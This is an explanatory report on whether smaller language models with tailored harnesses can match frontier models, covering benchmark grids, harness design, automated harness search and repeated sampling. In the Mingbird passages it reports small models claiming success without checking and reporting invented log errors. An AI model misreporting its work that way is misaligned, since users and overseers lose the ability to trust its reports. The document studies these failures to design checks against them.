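# Can smaller AI models with better harnesses match frontier models?

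## What is a harness, and what counts as matching a frontier model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to theirs but keep the parameters private. Other developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

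Much of what people want from these models takes many steps, such as repairing a program or turning a folder of receipts into a spreadsheet. To do this work, a model needs a harness, which many developers call a scaffold. This is the software that builds the model's prompts, offers it tools, runs its actions, checks the results and decides when to stop. The model and harness together make up an agent. Writing a harness costs much less than training a frontier model, so it matters a good deal whether a better harness can bring a smaller model up to frontier results. Several results from 2026 appear to show that it can, but the meanings of "smaller" and "match" vary among them.

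### From a prompt to a finished task

A model on its own can write the command that opens a file, but it can't open the file. Sukhareva (2026), in *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM*, adds that it can't run a command, carry a task over from one session to the next or check whether its code works. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, treat whatever the model outputs as a proposal, which the harness has to validate and then carry out or reject. They split the harness into six parts:

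- an interface that turns raw signals such as terminal output or screenshots into something the model can read
- a context manager, which selects what goes into each prompt
- the control loop
- an interface that turns the model's output into real operations
- a store for files and history
- a layer of tests, permissions and limits

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming. The user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the page that introduces a software project. Codex sends the model this request along with general instructions, descriptions of the available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), the rules on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. The model responds with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and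 its inputs. In this case, the call names the shell and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.

Nothing has happened on the user's machine yet. Codex now runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the full prompt back to the model. Now that it has the file's contents, the model can propose an edit, which Codex carries out before returning the result. This loop repeats until the model tells the user that the diagram is in place and makes no further tool call.

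Even in a job this small, the model works only with what the harness gives it. The prompt grows with every round, and a long task can take hundreds of tool calls. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a threshold. Users can also point Codex at any server that follows the same interface, which lets them change the model without changing the harness, or the reverse.

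Testing an agent means testing its model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The same model can therefore score differently in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

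### Smaller in what sense?

The obvious measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, but this can mean either the total or the number active for each token. Alibaba Cloud describes its open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from April 2026, as having 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active ones. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that each token passes through only part of the network. The total determines how much memory a machine needs to hold the model, and the active part largely determines the cost of running it. The two counts can rank models differently. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* covers a model with 27 billion parameters that narrowly beat one with 397 billion. The older model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, so the newer one has more active parameters despite its smaller total.

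Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so these models have to be compared by price instead of size. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. But cheap models can be large. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited*. A task can also be expensive despite a low price per token if the harness makes the model use many more tokens. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a model that used 65 times as many input tokens in one harness as in another, and scored lower in the harness that used more.

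The "frontier model" in a headline is often one that newer models have already overtaken. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, according to The AI Track's *Claude Opus 4.8 Launches With Better Agentic Coding*. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that it led one prominent ranking for about a week before Claude Fable 5 overtook it. On the day Opus 4.8 was released, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in restricted use. A cheap model that matched Opus 4.8 that July was therefore still slightly behind the frontier.

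### Three comparisons behind one headline

"Small model beats frontier model" can describe any of these:

- **Unequal harnesses.** The smaller model runs in a good harness, the frontier model in a plain or ill-fitting one, or in none.
- **Same harness.** Both models run in one harness.
- **Best against best.** Each model runs in whichever harness suits it best.

The gap has closed only if the smaller model with its best harness matches the frontier model with its best harness, since anyone who can pay for the frontier model can give it a good harness too.

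The most striking headlines tend to come from comparisons between models with unequal harnesses. Sukhareva reports that an independent researcher got Qwen3.6-27B to 90.0 on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs, by running it in Claude Code. That result was compared with Anthropic's published score of 79.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no comparable engineering behind it. In the developers' own published scores, Qwen was 2.4 points below Sonnet.

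*A.T.L.A.S*, a hobby project by itigges22, a business student at Virginia Tech, reports that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B scored 74.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using a single consumer graphics card. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 71.4% in the same table. ATLAS drafts three candidate solutions, picks one and repairs failures, whereas Sonnet got one attempt, and on a different selection of problems. The student acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The result is also less impressive beside that of DeepSeek V3.2, another open-weight model in the table, which scored 86.2% in a single attempt at about half ATLAS's cost per task.

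To see all three comparisons in one place one needs a grid of models and harnesses. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolyWorkBench*, published one in July 2026. They wrote 67 office tasks in ten languages, such as drawing up an English spreadsheet from Japanese receipts, and ran eight models in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, an open-source harness named OpenClaw, and Hermes, a minimal one that offers only a shell. Scripts inspect the finished files and give partial credit, so a score of 0.8 means that the agent earned 80% of the available credit on average, and doesn't mean that it finished 80% of the tasks. Each figure comes from the best of up to three runs. These are four of the eight models:

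| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.887 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.709 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 0.793 | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.682 |

Whether Qwen, with 3 billion active parameters, matches Anthropic's flagship, Opus 4.8, depends on which harnesses are compared. Both models score highest in Claude Code, where Qwen is well short, at 0.793 to Opus 4.8's 0.923. In Codex, Qwen trails by only 0.016, which is close to a tie because some scores differ by 0.01 to 0.02 between the paper's own tables. Comparing Qwen in Claude Code with Opus 4.8 in Codex (0.698) puts Qwen ahead, but only because the harnesses differ. Qwen's best score roughly matches that of the previous flagship, Opus 4.7, which is 0.800.

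Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is harder to classify. It beats Opus 4.8 in three of four harnesses, and by a wide margin in Codex. On this evidence, it is the better choice for a company that has already settled on Codex. But its best score in any harness is 0.887, below the 0.923 Opus 4.8 scores in Claude Code. So a model can win most same-harness comparisons and still have a lower best score, though the gap here is narrow.

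Poor fit between model and harness probably explains at least part of why a strong model would do so badly in Codex. Li and colleagues kept each harness's prompts and tool definitions fixed for all models, and laboratories build harnesses around their own models. Running a DeepSeek model in Claude Code for *kw-bench* (2026) required redirecting the helper models and entering the size of the context window by hand, because Claude Code doesn't have that figure for unfamiliar models. The connection between harness and benchmark can matter even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a harness that scored 19.1% through a minimal adapter and 73.4% through a full one. Because the setup can change scores this much, a frontier model's bad result in an unfamiliar harness is weak evidence about the model.

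A tie between models in the same harness can also mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes harnesses that carry out every critical step and leave the model to fill in templates. Strong and weak models then get the same score because the benchmark no longer measures the model. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed harness as a valid way to rank models, but say the ranking holds only for that harness.

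Comparing each model in its best harness is difficult in practice because nobody knows which harness that is, only which is the best that somebody has tried. Some developers do try several harnesses for their rivals' models. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports the best of Claude Opus 4.6's results from three harnesses, and Sukhareva notes that Moonshot compared Kimi K3, in Moonshot's own harness, with other models' best scores across harnesses. These are about as good as published comparisons get, but they still favour whichever model has had more hours of tuning.

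### Matching on what?

So far "match" has meant equal accuracy, but many buyers care more about accuracy per dollar, and cheaper models look much stronger on that measure. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial research questions, ran its models in the same harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2% at $4.06 a query, and Kimi K3 scored 46.4% at $0.90. Kimi K3 was 2.8 points less accurate at under a quarter of the price. That is very good value for somebody with ten thousand routine queries, but not for somebody with a single question that only the more expensive model would answer correctly.

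Reliability is a stricter standard. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), as Anthropic calculates in its guide to evaluations. Two agents that solve the same number of tasks at least once can still differ in reliability. In *scBench-Long* (2026), a set of 21 long biology tasks with three attempts at each, GPT-5.4 in a harness named PI and the newer GPT-5.5 in Codex both solved six tasks at least once, but GPT-5.5 solved two tasks on all three attempts and GPT-5.4 solved none on all three. A higher average doesn't guarantee higher reliability either. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of agent tasks, Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 68.7, up from its predecessor's 65.4, while the score that counts only tasks passed on all three attempts fell from 51.0 to 50.0.

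The weakest sense of "match" is success on a single chosen example. In PolyWorkBench, when both models run in Claude Code, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Opus 4.8 tie at 0.850 on the three German tasks, but Opus 4.8 leads 0.881 to 0.571 on the four Spanish tasks. A demonstration in German alone would have made the models look equal. The same concern applies to attempts to reproduce Claude Mythos's security findings with cheap models.

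### A better harness or a better small model?

A cheap agent may reach a level that only a frontier model reached a year before, either because someone built a better harness around an existing model or because someone trained a better small model. Such training can include distillation, which uses a stronger model's outputs as training data. The cause affects how long a lead in capability lasts, because a new harness can improve the performance of models that people have already downloaded, while a better small model requires a new training run.

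Qwen3-14B has been improved both with a harness and with further training. ATLAS raised its LiveCodeBench score from 54.9% to 74.6% by adding a harness, without changing the model's parameters. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* trained the same model further on 24,000 programming problems, using 48 Nvidia B200 chips for four days, and raised its single-attempt score from 60.79% to 67.87%. The two projects used different versions of the benchmark, and ATLAS uses more computation on each problem, so its larger gain doesn't show that a harness is a better use of resources than further training.

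To separate the effects of training and the harness, an experimenter has to hold one constant. Alibaba Cloud held the harness constant when it ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and its predecessor, a model of the same size, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The score rose from 40.5 to 51.5 with the newer model, and none of that gain came from a change in harness.

Replications rarely separate the model's contribution from the harness's so cleanly. VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, scores 94.3 on a 2026 mathematics contest thanks to its training, and *The Leverage Ratio* reports another 2.8 points from a checking procedure that leaves the parameters unchanged. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* describes an attempt to distil a frontier model's skill at *using a harness* into a small model, which involves both the model and the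 harness. Guo and colleagues see this as a general trend, in which developers increasingly train into the model the planning, tool use and error recovery that the harness once had to supply.

The Qwen3.6-27B result from Sukhareva's article also combines a model change with a harness change. Alibaba reported a score of 77.2 for the model on SWE-bench Verified, up from 75.0 for the previous model of that size. The engineered run in Claude Code reached 90.0, another 12.8 points higher.

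## How does a harness make up for what a smaller model lacks?

A harness doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can only raise a score by making the model's job easier. In routine work, much of the difficulty is the same in every case, including the order of the steps, the tools that matter, and the company's unwritten rules. Someone can work these out once and write them into the harness, so the model only has to handle what differs between cases. Yang, Zhao and colleagues tested this idea at Carnegie Mellon University on seven business tasks in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (July 2026).

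### A budget task, step by step

One of the seven tasks is to process a company's equipment requests. The agent has to collect the requests, look up prices and department budgets, and tell each manager what their request will cost. If a department goes over its budget, the agent draws on an emergency reserve. If that isn't enough, it cuts items according to company policy and lists the cuts in a file.

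The generic harness supplies a simple prompt and a broad set of tools and leaves the planning to the model. With this harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the frontier model in the study, scores 97.3% at 22 cents per case. Gemma-4-26b-a4b, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, scores 75.0%.

The tailored harness makes three changes. Its prompt sets out the whole procedure as a fixed sequence of steps, so Gemma no longer has to plan. It hides the tools that the task doesn't need. It also adds a hook, a small script that runs whenever the model calls a certain tool. This hook compares each outgoing message with the last one to the same person. If the two are identical, it blocks the new message and returns an error telling Gemma to move on to the next step or finish. This keeps Gemma from sending the same message for the rest of the run, though it can still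 make arithmetic mistakes.

With these changes Gemma scores 98.3%, one point above Gemini. That lead amounts to about two runs out of 180 (60 test cases, three runs each), so the two models are effectively tied. Gemma's cost per case also fell from 3.9 cents to 1.7, or 8% of Gemini's cost, and its time fell from 77 seconds to 33, presumably because it wasted fewer steps.

### Five kinds of failure

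Yang and colleagues sort agents' failures by the ability that fell short: knowledge, instruction-following, tool use, long context or planning. A failed run often involves several of these. Of the tailored harnesses they inspected, 81% addressed knowledge failures, 81% instruction-following failures, 62% tool-use failures and 33% long-context failures. The most common repair by far was adding text to the prompt (86%).

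Many knowledge failures happen because the instructions leave out local facts. In the anomaly-detection task, the agent looks for faults in sensor readings in a database, and the tailored harness gives Gemma the naming scheme for the tables. Such text is easy to add, but it makes the prompt longer and gives the model more rules to keep track of, so it can cause failures of the other kinds.

In an instruction-following failure, the model is given a rule but breaks it. Repeating the rule may help, but the harness can enforce it with code. For example, for the task of writing automated tests for a website, Gemma's harness has a hook that requires the tests to run successfully.

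Tool-use failures include choosing the wrong tool and formatting a call incorrectly. Qwen3-coder-30b-a3b, the second small model in the study, occasionally writes its calls in XML when the harness expects JSON. The usual fixes are to offer fewer tools or combine a common sequence of calls into one tool. The anomaly harness cuts more than 40 tools to seven, including a new one for querying the database. Ministral-3-8b, the smallest of the three models, has trouble editing files, so its harness for the website tests adds new tools for that. Because the models fail in different ways, a harness tailored to one doesn't work as well with another.

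Long-context failures happen when the model loses track of something earlier in the run, or when irrelevant output distracts it. The new database tool also addresses these failures, since the default tool strained Gemma's context. With the naming scheme, the shorter tool list and the new tool, Gemma's score on anomaly detection rose from 5.0% to 99.4%, about the same as Gemini's 98.9%.

Trimming what a model sees can also hurt its performance. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models of one to nine billion parameters running on a consumer graphics card. When a command prints a lot of text, the harness keeps only the last 2,500 characters and adds a note telling the model to save long output to a file and read it there. In one test, a log contained three error lines about 4,600 characters from the end, so the harness cut them. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma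 4 didn't save the output to a file, and it reported three plausible error lines that weren't in the log. It scored 0.35 with trimming and 1.00 without.

The simplest repair for planning failures is a fixed plan, as in the budget task. When the steps depend on what the agent finds, the harness can still improve a single decision. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Qwen3-8B had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. In the original harness, its second search just restated the question, and it never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The improved harness had it search for the name it had identified in the first round. It then retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

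The more ambitious way to compensate for weak planning and difficulty with long context is to use sub-agents, separate runs of a model that each get their own prompt and one piece of the task. None of the successful harnesses in the Carnegie Mellon study used them. Mingbird can hand work to sub-agents, but only if the model writes a plan with at least four pending items, and the 2-billion-parameter model never did so in six test runs. Dividing up a task requires planning, which the model was already weak at.

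In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on or off. On GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that call for web searches and reading files, having the model delegate to sub-agents instead of using tools directly lowered its score from 15.2% to 12.7% with reasoning off. With reasoning on in the coordinating model, sub-agents raised the GAIA score slightly, from 21.8% to 23.0%, and raised the score on AIME, a mathematics contest, from 40.0% to 55.0%. Sub-agents seem to help only when the coordinating model can plan.

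### Checking claims of completion and breaking loops

Small models often stop before creating the required files, report success without checking, or repeat one action until time runs out. So before the Mingbird harness accepts a model's statement that it has finished, it checks that the model did some work, runs the task's own tests if there are any, compares the model's summary with the files in the folder, and looks for unfinished items in the plan. It also reminds the model to update its to-do list and shows it the task again. If a check fails, the harness sends the model back to work with a specific next action.

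Wang and Huang ran 18 tasks with each of four models, for a total of 72 runs. In 40 runs, Mingbird rejected the model's claim to have finished at least once, and in 20 of those the model went on to produce every required file. To measure how much the checks help, Wang and Huang took 18 other tasks and switched off everything except the repeat of the task text. The 2-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710, with a 95% interval of 0.064 to 0.246 for the difference.

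Telling a small model to check its work seems to be a poor substitute for having the harness check it. The researchers added an instruction to Mingbird and three other harnesses, telling the model to re-read the task, verify each required file and continue if anything was missing. None of the other three closed its gap to Mingbird by a detectable amount, and the strongest of them, goose, fell from 0.327 to 0.281. There was only one run per task, so the test could have missed a small effect.

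To catch loops, Mingbird records the tool and inputs of every call. After five calls in a row to the same tool, it sends the model a warning, at most three times per task. After eight in a row, it disables the tool for the rest of the task if four successive calls had identical inputs. This works on simple loops, but in one run a 4-billion-parameter model alternated between loading two instruction files from step 196 until it hit the step limit, and never wrote the required file. The block never took effect because no two successive calls were identical. The developers tried a broader rule but dropped it because it also interrupted runs where the model had good reason to consult several files. A harness catches only the loops its developers anticipated, whereas a frontier model would usually notice that it was repeating itself.

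### Running code instead of calculating, searching instead of recalling

Besides steering the model, a harness can give it tools that do part of the work. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example from 2023, program-aided language, in which the model translates a problem into Python and an interpreter computes the answer. This method gave more accurate results on 13 reasoning tasks than much larger models of the time.

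Liu and Ran measured the effect in November 2026 in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*. They wrote word problems that let them vary the length of the numbers and the number of operations separately. They then trained three versions of Qwen3-8B on the same questions, one to answer in words, one to write Python and one to write Lean, a language best known for checking proofs. On 500 problems with six-digit numbers, the version that answered in words got 38.4% right, the Python version 95.0% and the Lean version 94.6%.

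They also gave several untrained models the same six-digit problems with a single worked example. When their results are added up, Qwen3-8B solved 94.2% by writing Lean, while Qwen3.5-27B solved 46.0% by answering in words. The larger model solved 97.8% when it could write Lean too, so with equal tools it was still slightly ahead. Both models had their internal reasoning switched off, which probably lowers scores most when a model has to do long multiplication in words.

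An interpreter carries out the calculation, but the model still has to set it up correctly. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote programs in Lean, its accuracy fell from 86.5% on problems with two operations to 44.0% on problems with four. Nearly all of its programs still ran (98.3% and 96.3%), so most of the new errors came from programs that ran but computed the wrong thing.

Searching documents can replace recall in a similar way, though less completely. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about fusion science. Access to the literature raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to 48.5, still below the four best models. It helped GPT-5.4 much less, presumably because that model already knew more of the material. On GAIA, Żywot and colleagues found that search, code and file tools raised Qwen3-8B's score from 4.8% to 15.2% with reasoning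 off. That beat Qwen3-32B without tools (9.1%) but not with them (20.6%). On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the same tools lowered the 8B model's score from 44.9% to 39.9%. They attribute the drop to retrieved text displacing correct answers the model already had.

An interpreter returns the answer itself, but a model has to read search results and recognise what matters in them, which small models often do badly. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, October 2026) tested nine open-weight models on finding the functions that a bug report required changing. All of them had plain text search, and in some runs they also had tools that search code by meaning or follow the links between its parts. These extra tools raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 11.4% to 21.4%. When the tools were replaced with placebos that looked the same but returned random pieces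 of the codebase, most models did no better than with plain text search. So the benefit came from the information the tools returned, though for the smallest models part of it came from the tools printing function names in a form they could copy.

Bellam preregistered a prediction that Qwen3-4B with the extra tools would come within five points of Qwen3-32B without them. The smaller model trailed by 4.6 points, but the margin of error extended past five, so the prediction failed.

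A follow-up experiment suggests that tools can't do more partly because smaller models are worse at using the right code even when they are given it. Bellam put the correct functions into the results of a search made before the agent's first turn. This raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the 1.7B model, 16.4 for the 4B and 21.4 for the 32B, even though the smaller models had more room to improve because they found the right code less often on their own. After adjusting for that difference, the 32B model used the supplied functions about four times as often as the 1.7B model.

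Older models did even worse. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B passages guaranteed to contain the answer. On questions the model couldn't answer alone, it got only 14.6% right, or about 21% with more lenient marking. The passages also caused it to miss 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without them.

### An automated search for a better harness

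Nobody wrote the budget-approval harness by hand. Yang and colleagues built a program that searches for good harnesses, and it arrived at this one after 23 rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro does the thinking in the search, as a "meta-agent" that edits the harness of another agent. Each round goes like this:

1. **Sample.** The program picks a harness from those it has kept so far, favouring any that is the best on at least one training case. It runs the small model in that harness on a batch of training cases and saves complete logs.
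2. **Diagnose.** Gemini reads the logs, the harness's code and notes on earlier edits, and works out what went wrong.
3. **Edit.** It changes the code, for example by adding a hook, a tool or a paragraph of instructions. A quick check catches edits that don't run.
4. **Validate.** The small model repeats the same batch in the new harness. If it does better, the program tries the harness on a separate validation set, and keeps it if the score improves on earlier ones.

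A typical task has 100 cases. The search uses 20 for training and 20 for validation, and the other 60 are held out for the final test. The method builds on *Meta-Harness* (2026), which gave a coding agent access to all the earlier harnesses with their scores and logs, and let it choose what to read and how much to rewrite.

Finding out whether an edit to a harness helped takes a lot of computation. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) points out that a test suite can easily show whether a change to ordinary code is correct, but judging a change to a harness takes many runs of an agent that behaves differently each time. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports results on GAIA2, another benchmark of assistant tasks. Meta-Harness tried every candidate on all 140 scenarios and peaked at 61.5% after 1,400 runs, while AutoSaddler, which is more selective, reached 67.7% after 391.

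Yang and colleagues found it worthwhile to spend the budget on diagnosis. The budget allowed more rounds with Gemini 3 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the resulting harnesses were worse. Raw logs worked better than summaries, which sometimes left out the detail that explained a failure. The researchers also recommend running several short searches instead of one long one.

### How close the small models came

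These are the average results over all seven tasks:

| Model | Accuracy, generic harness | Accuracy, tailored harness | Cost per case, generic | Cost per case, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | not tested | $1.735 | not tested |
| Gemma-4-26b-a4b | 31.4% | 80.2% | $0.043 | $0.071 |
| Qwen3-coder-30b-a3b | 26.9% | 74.8% | $0.085 | $0.064 |
| Ministral-3-8b | 9.5% | 25.0% | $0.110 | $0.099 |

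Of 21 pairings of a small model with a task, 16 improved significantly and seven closed the gap with Gemini. Gemma recovered about 89% of Gemini's accuracy at 4% of its cost. The weakest model gained the least, and Ministral stayed at zero on two tasks.

Some of the gains are so large because the starting points were so low. In the generic harness, Gemma scored 5.0% on anomaly detection, 5.0% on sending alerts about low stock, and 1.1% on managing a shopping website. Its runs on these tasks took six to seven minutes on average, longer than Gemini's. With a better tool and a few facts, Gemma reached 99.4% on anomaly detection, so it nearly had the ability it needed and was struggling with the procedure. The 49-point rise in its average therefore reflects how badly the generic harness suited it as much as what a good one can add.

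The tailored harness helped less when a task's difficulty came from the details of each case. Gemma scored 45.6% on the shopping website, compared with Gemini's 76.7%, and 65.0% on restructuring code, compared with 86.1%. Codebases differ and users want different things, so a harness can supply less in advance. Yang and colleagues measured this variation by comparing the sequences of tool calls that a frontier model made on different cases of the same task. The more these sequences varied, the lower the small models scored with tailored harnesses, with a correlation of −0.96 across the seven tasks.

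The seven tasks differ in more than the diversity of their workflows, so the researchers also tested diversity directly. They built versions of the budget and attendance tasks with more or fewer distinct workflows, such as totalling costs, working out what remains of a budget, or deciding on approval. Average accuracy with tailored harnesses fell from 89.1% in the least varied versions to 68.0% in the most varied. This is good evidence that the method works because of repetition. It also suggests that a company with mixed requests should sort them first and use a separate harness for each kind.

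Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with an improved harness beat Qwen3-32B with the original harness on single-attempt accuracy on HotpotQA. But on the questions labelled hard, none of the 40 harnesses from one search brought the 8B model up to the 32B model's level.

### Is it a fair comparison?

The study tested Gemini only with the generic harness, so it doesn't show that any of these small models can match Gemini when each model has its best harness. Gemini had room to improve. It scored 86.7% on stock alerts, where Qwen reached 96.7% with a tailored harness, and 85.7% on website tests, where Gemma reached 98.1%. A tailored harness might also have reduced Gemini's cost of $5.79 per stock alert case, since a better harness cut Qwen's cost on that task from 21 cents to 6. Running the same search for Gemini would have been easy and very informative. The study does show that a company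 with a repetitive task can often replace a frontier model in an ordinary harness with a far cheaper model in a tailored one.

The small models also had a frontier model's help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote their harnesses. Gemini isn't needed once the search is over, so it doesn't affect the running cost. Small models could perhaps do more of this work themselves. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write tools. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better with those tools than with its own, and its score on a hard set of problems about tables rose from 0.7 to 38.8. Writing a tool is only part of writing a harness, though, and the poor results with Gemini 3 Flash suggest that diagnosing failures still benefits from a strong model.

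The search for a harness also costs money. Yang and colleagues say that it pays for itself after 13 runs on average, which matches the cost of a single $20 search divided by the average saving of about $1.66 per run. But they ran three searches for each pairing and kept the best harness, which brings the cost to $60. The costly stock-alert task also raises the average saving a lot. Budget approval saves only 20 cents per case, so it takes about 300 cases to recover $60. That is a small number for a company that handles thousands of requests, but one with 40 a month would wait more than seven months. Somebody also has to prepare cases with known answers for the search to learn from, and the search has to be repeated when the company changes to a new small model.

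Money spent on searching for a better harness might be better spent on extra attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Without access to the tests, the models averaged 68.2% in the starting harness and 67.4% in harnesses from an automated search. When each model made five attempts in the starting harness and chose the one it judged best, the average was 72.3%.

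The Carnegie Mellon study has no such baseline, but its numbers allow a rough check. Gemma started at 5.0% on anomaly detection, so five attempts per case could solve at most 25% of the cases, even with a perfect way of choosing the right answer. Extra attempts therefore can't account for its rise to 99.4%. On budget approval, where Gemma started at 75.0%, they might well have closed most of the gap, but five attempts in the generic harness would cost about 20 cents, nearly as much as one attempt with Gemini.

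## Can many cheap attempts stand in for one expensive one?

The simplest way to use a cheap model's price advantage is to run it on the same task several times. A model's output is partly random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. This works in any harness as long as there is a way to pick out a correct result, which for many tasks is harder than producing one.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

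Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call the average of this probability over a set of tasks "coverage", or pass@k.

If a cheap model succeeds 20% of the time and an expensive one succeeds 70% of the time, six cheap attempts are more likely to produce a right answer than one expensive attempt. Five cheap attempts include at least one right answer 67.2% of the time, and six do 73.8% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). If a cheap attempt costs a twentieth as much as an expensive one, six cost 30% as much. Someone who can check each result as it arrives and stop at the first success needs only 3.7 of the six attempts on average, which cost 18% as much as one expensive attempt.

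But the user still has to submit one answer, and an answer picked at random from the six is right only 20% of the time. To choose well, the user needs a verifier, which can be a test suite, a proof checker, another program or a model.

Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt has a 20% chance of yielding an accepted right answer and an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) of yielding an accepted wrong one, so on average 71% of accepted answers are right (0.2/0.28). More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but they don't change that percentage.

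Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a user who submits one of the accepted answers at random:

success after k attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. With a = 0.2 and s = 0.28, six attempts succeed 61.5% of the time instead of 73.8%. The cheap model needs twelve attempts to pass 70%, which cost 60% as much as using the expensive model, and more attempts can never raise its success rate above 71.4%.

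The ceiling drops quickly as tasks get harder. If p is 5%, the ceiling with the same verifier is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 34%. Raising it to 70% would require a verifier that accepts only about 2% of wrong answers.

### Why an average success rate misleads

A score of 20% on a benchmark could mean that the model has a 20% chance of solving each task. It could also mean that the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, in which case six attempts per task still give 20%. Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between, so putting the average into the formula overstates coverage.

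Assuming that all problems are equally hard can greatly overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. Iyengar studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older 8-billion-parameter model, on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. On average, the model solves a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

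*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects the curve. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over the benchmark can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because the remaining failures are increasingly on nearly impossible problems. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and more attempts don't help if its true success rate is zero.

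### The experiments of 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs. The model solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

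Their price comparison is more relevant to a buyer because it used only five attempts and the same harness for every model. Five attempts with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

In both comparisons, though, a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, which a developer with a new bug doesn't have. With 250 attempts, even a small flaw in the tests matters. If each wrong repair had a 1% chance of passing, a problem that the model can't solve would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of counting as solved. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in image generation by also counting only the prompts where at least two attempts pass. Brown and colleagues found unreliable tests in 11.3%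 of the SWE-bench Lite problems, but got similar results after removing those problems.

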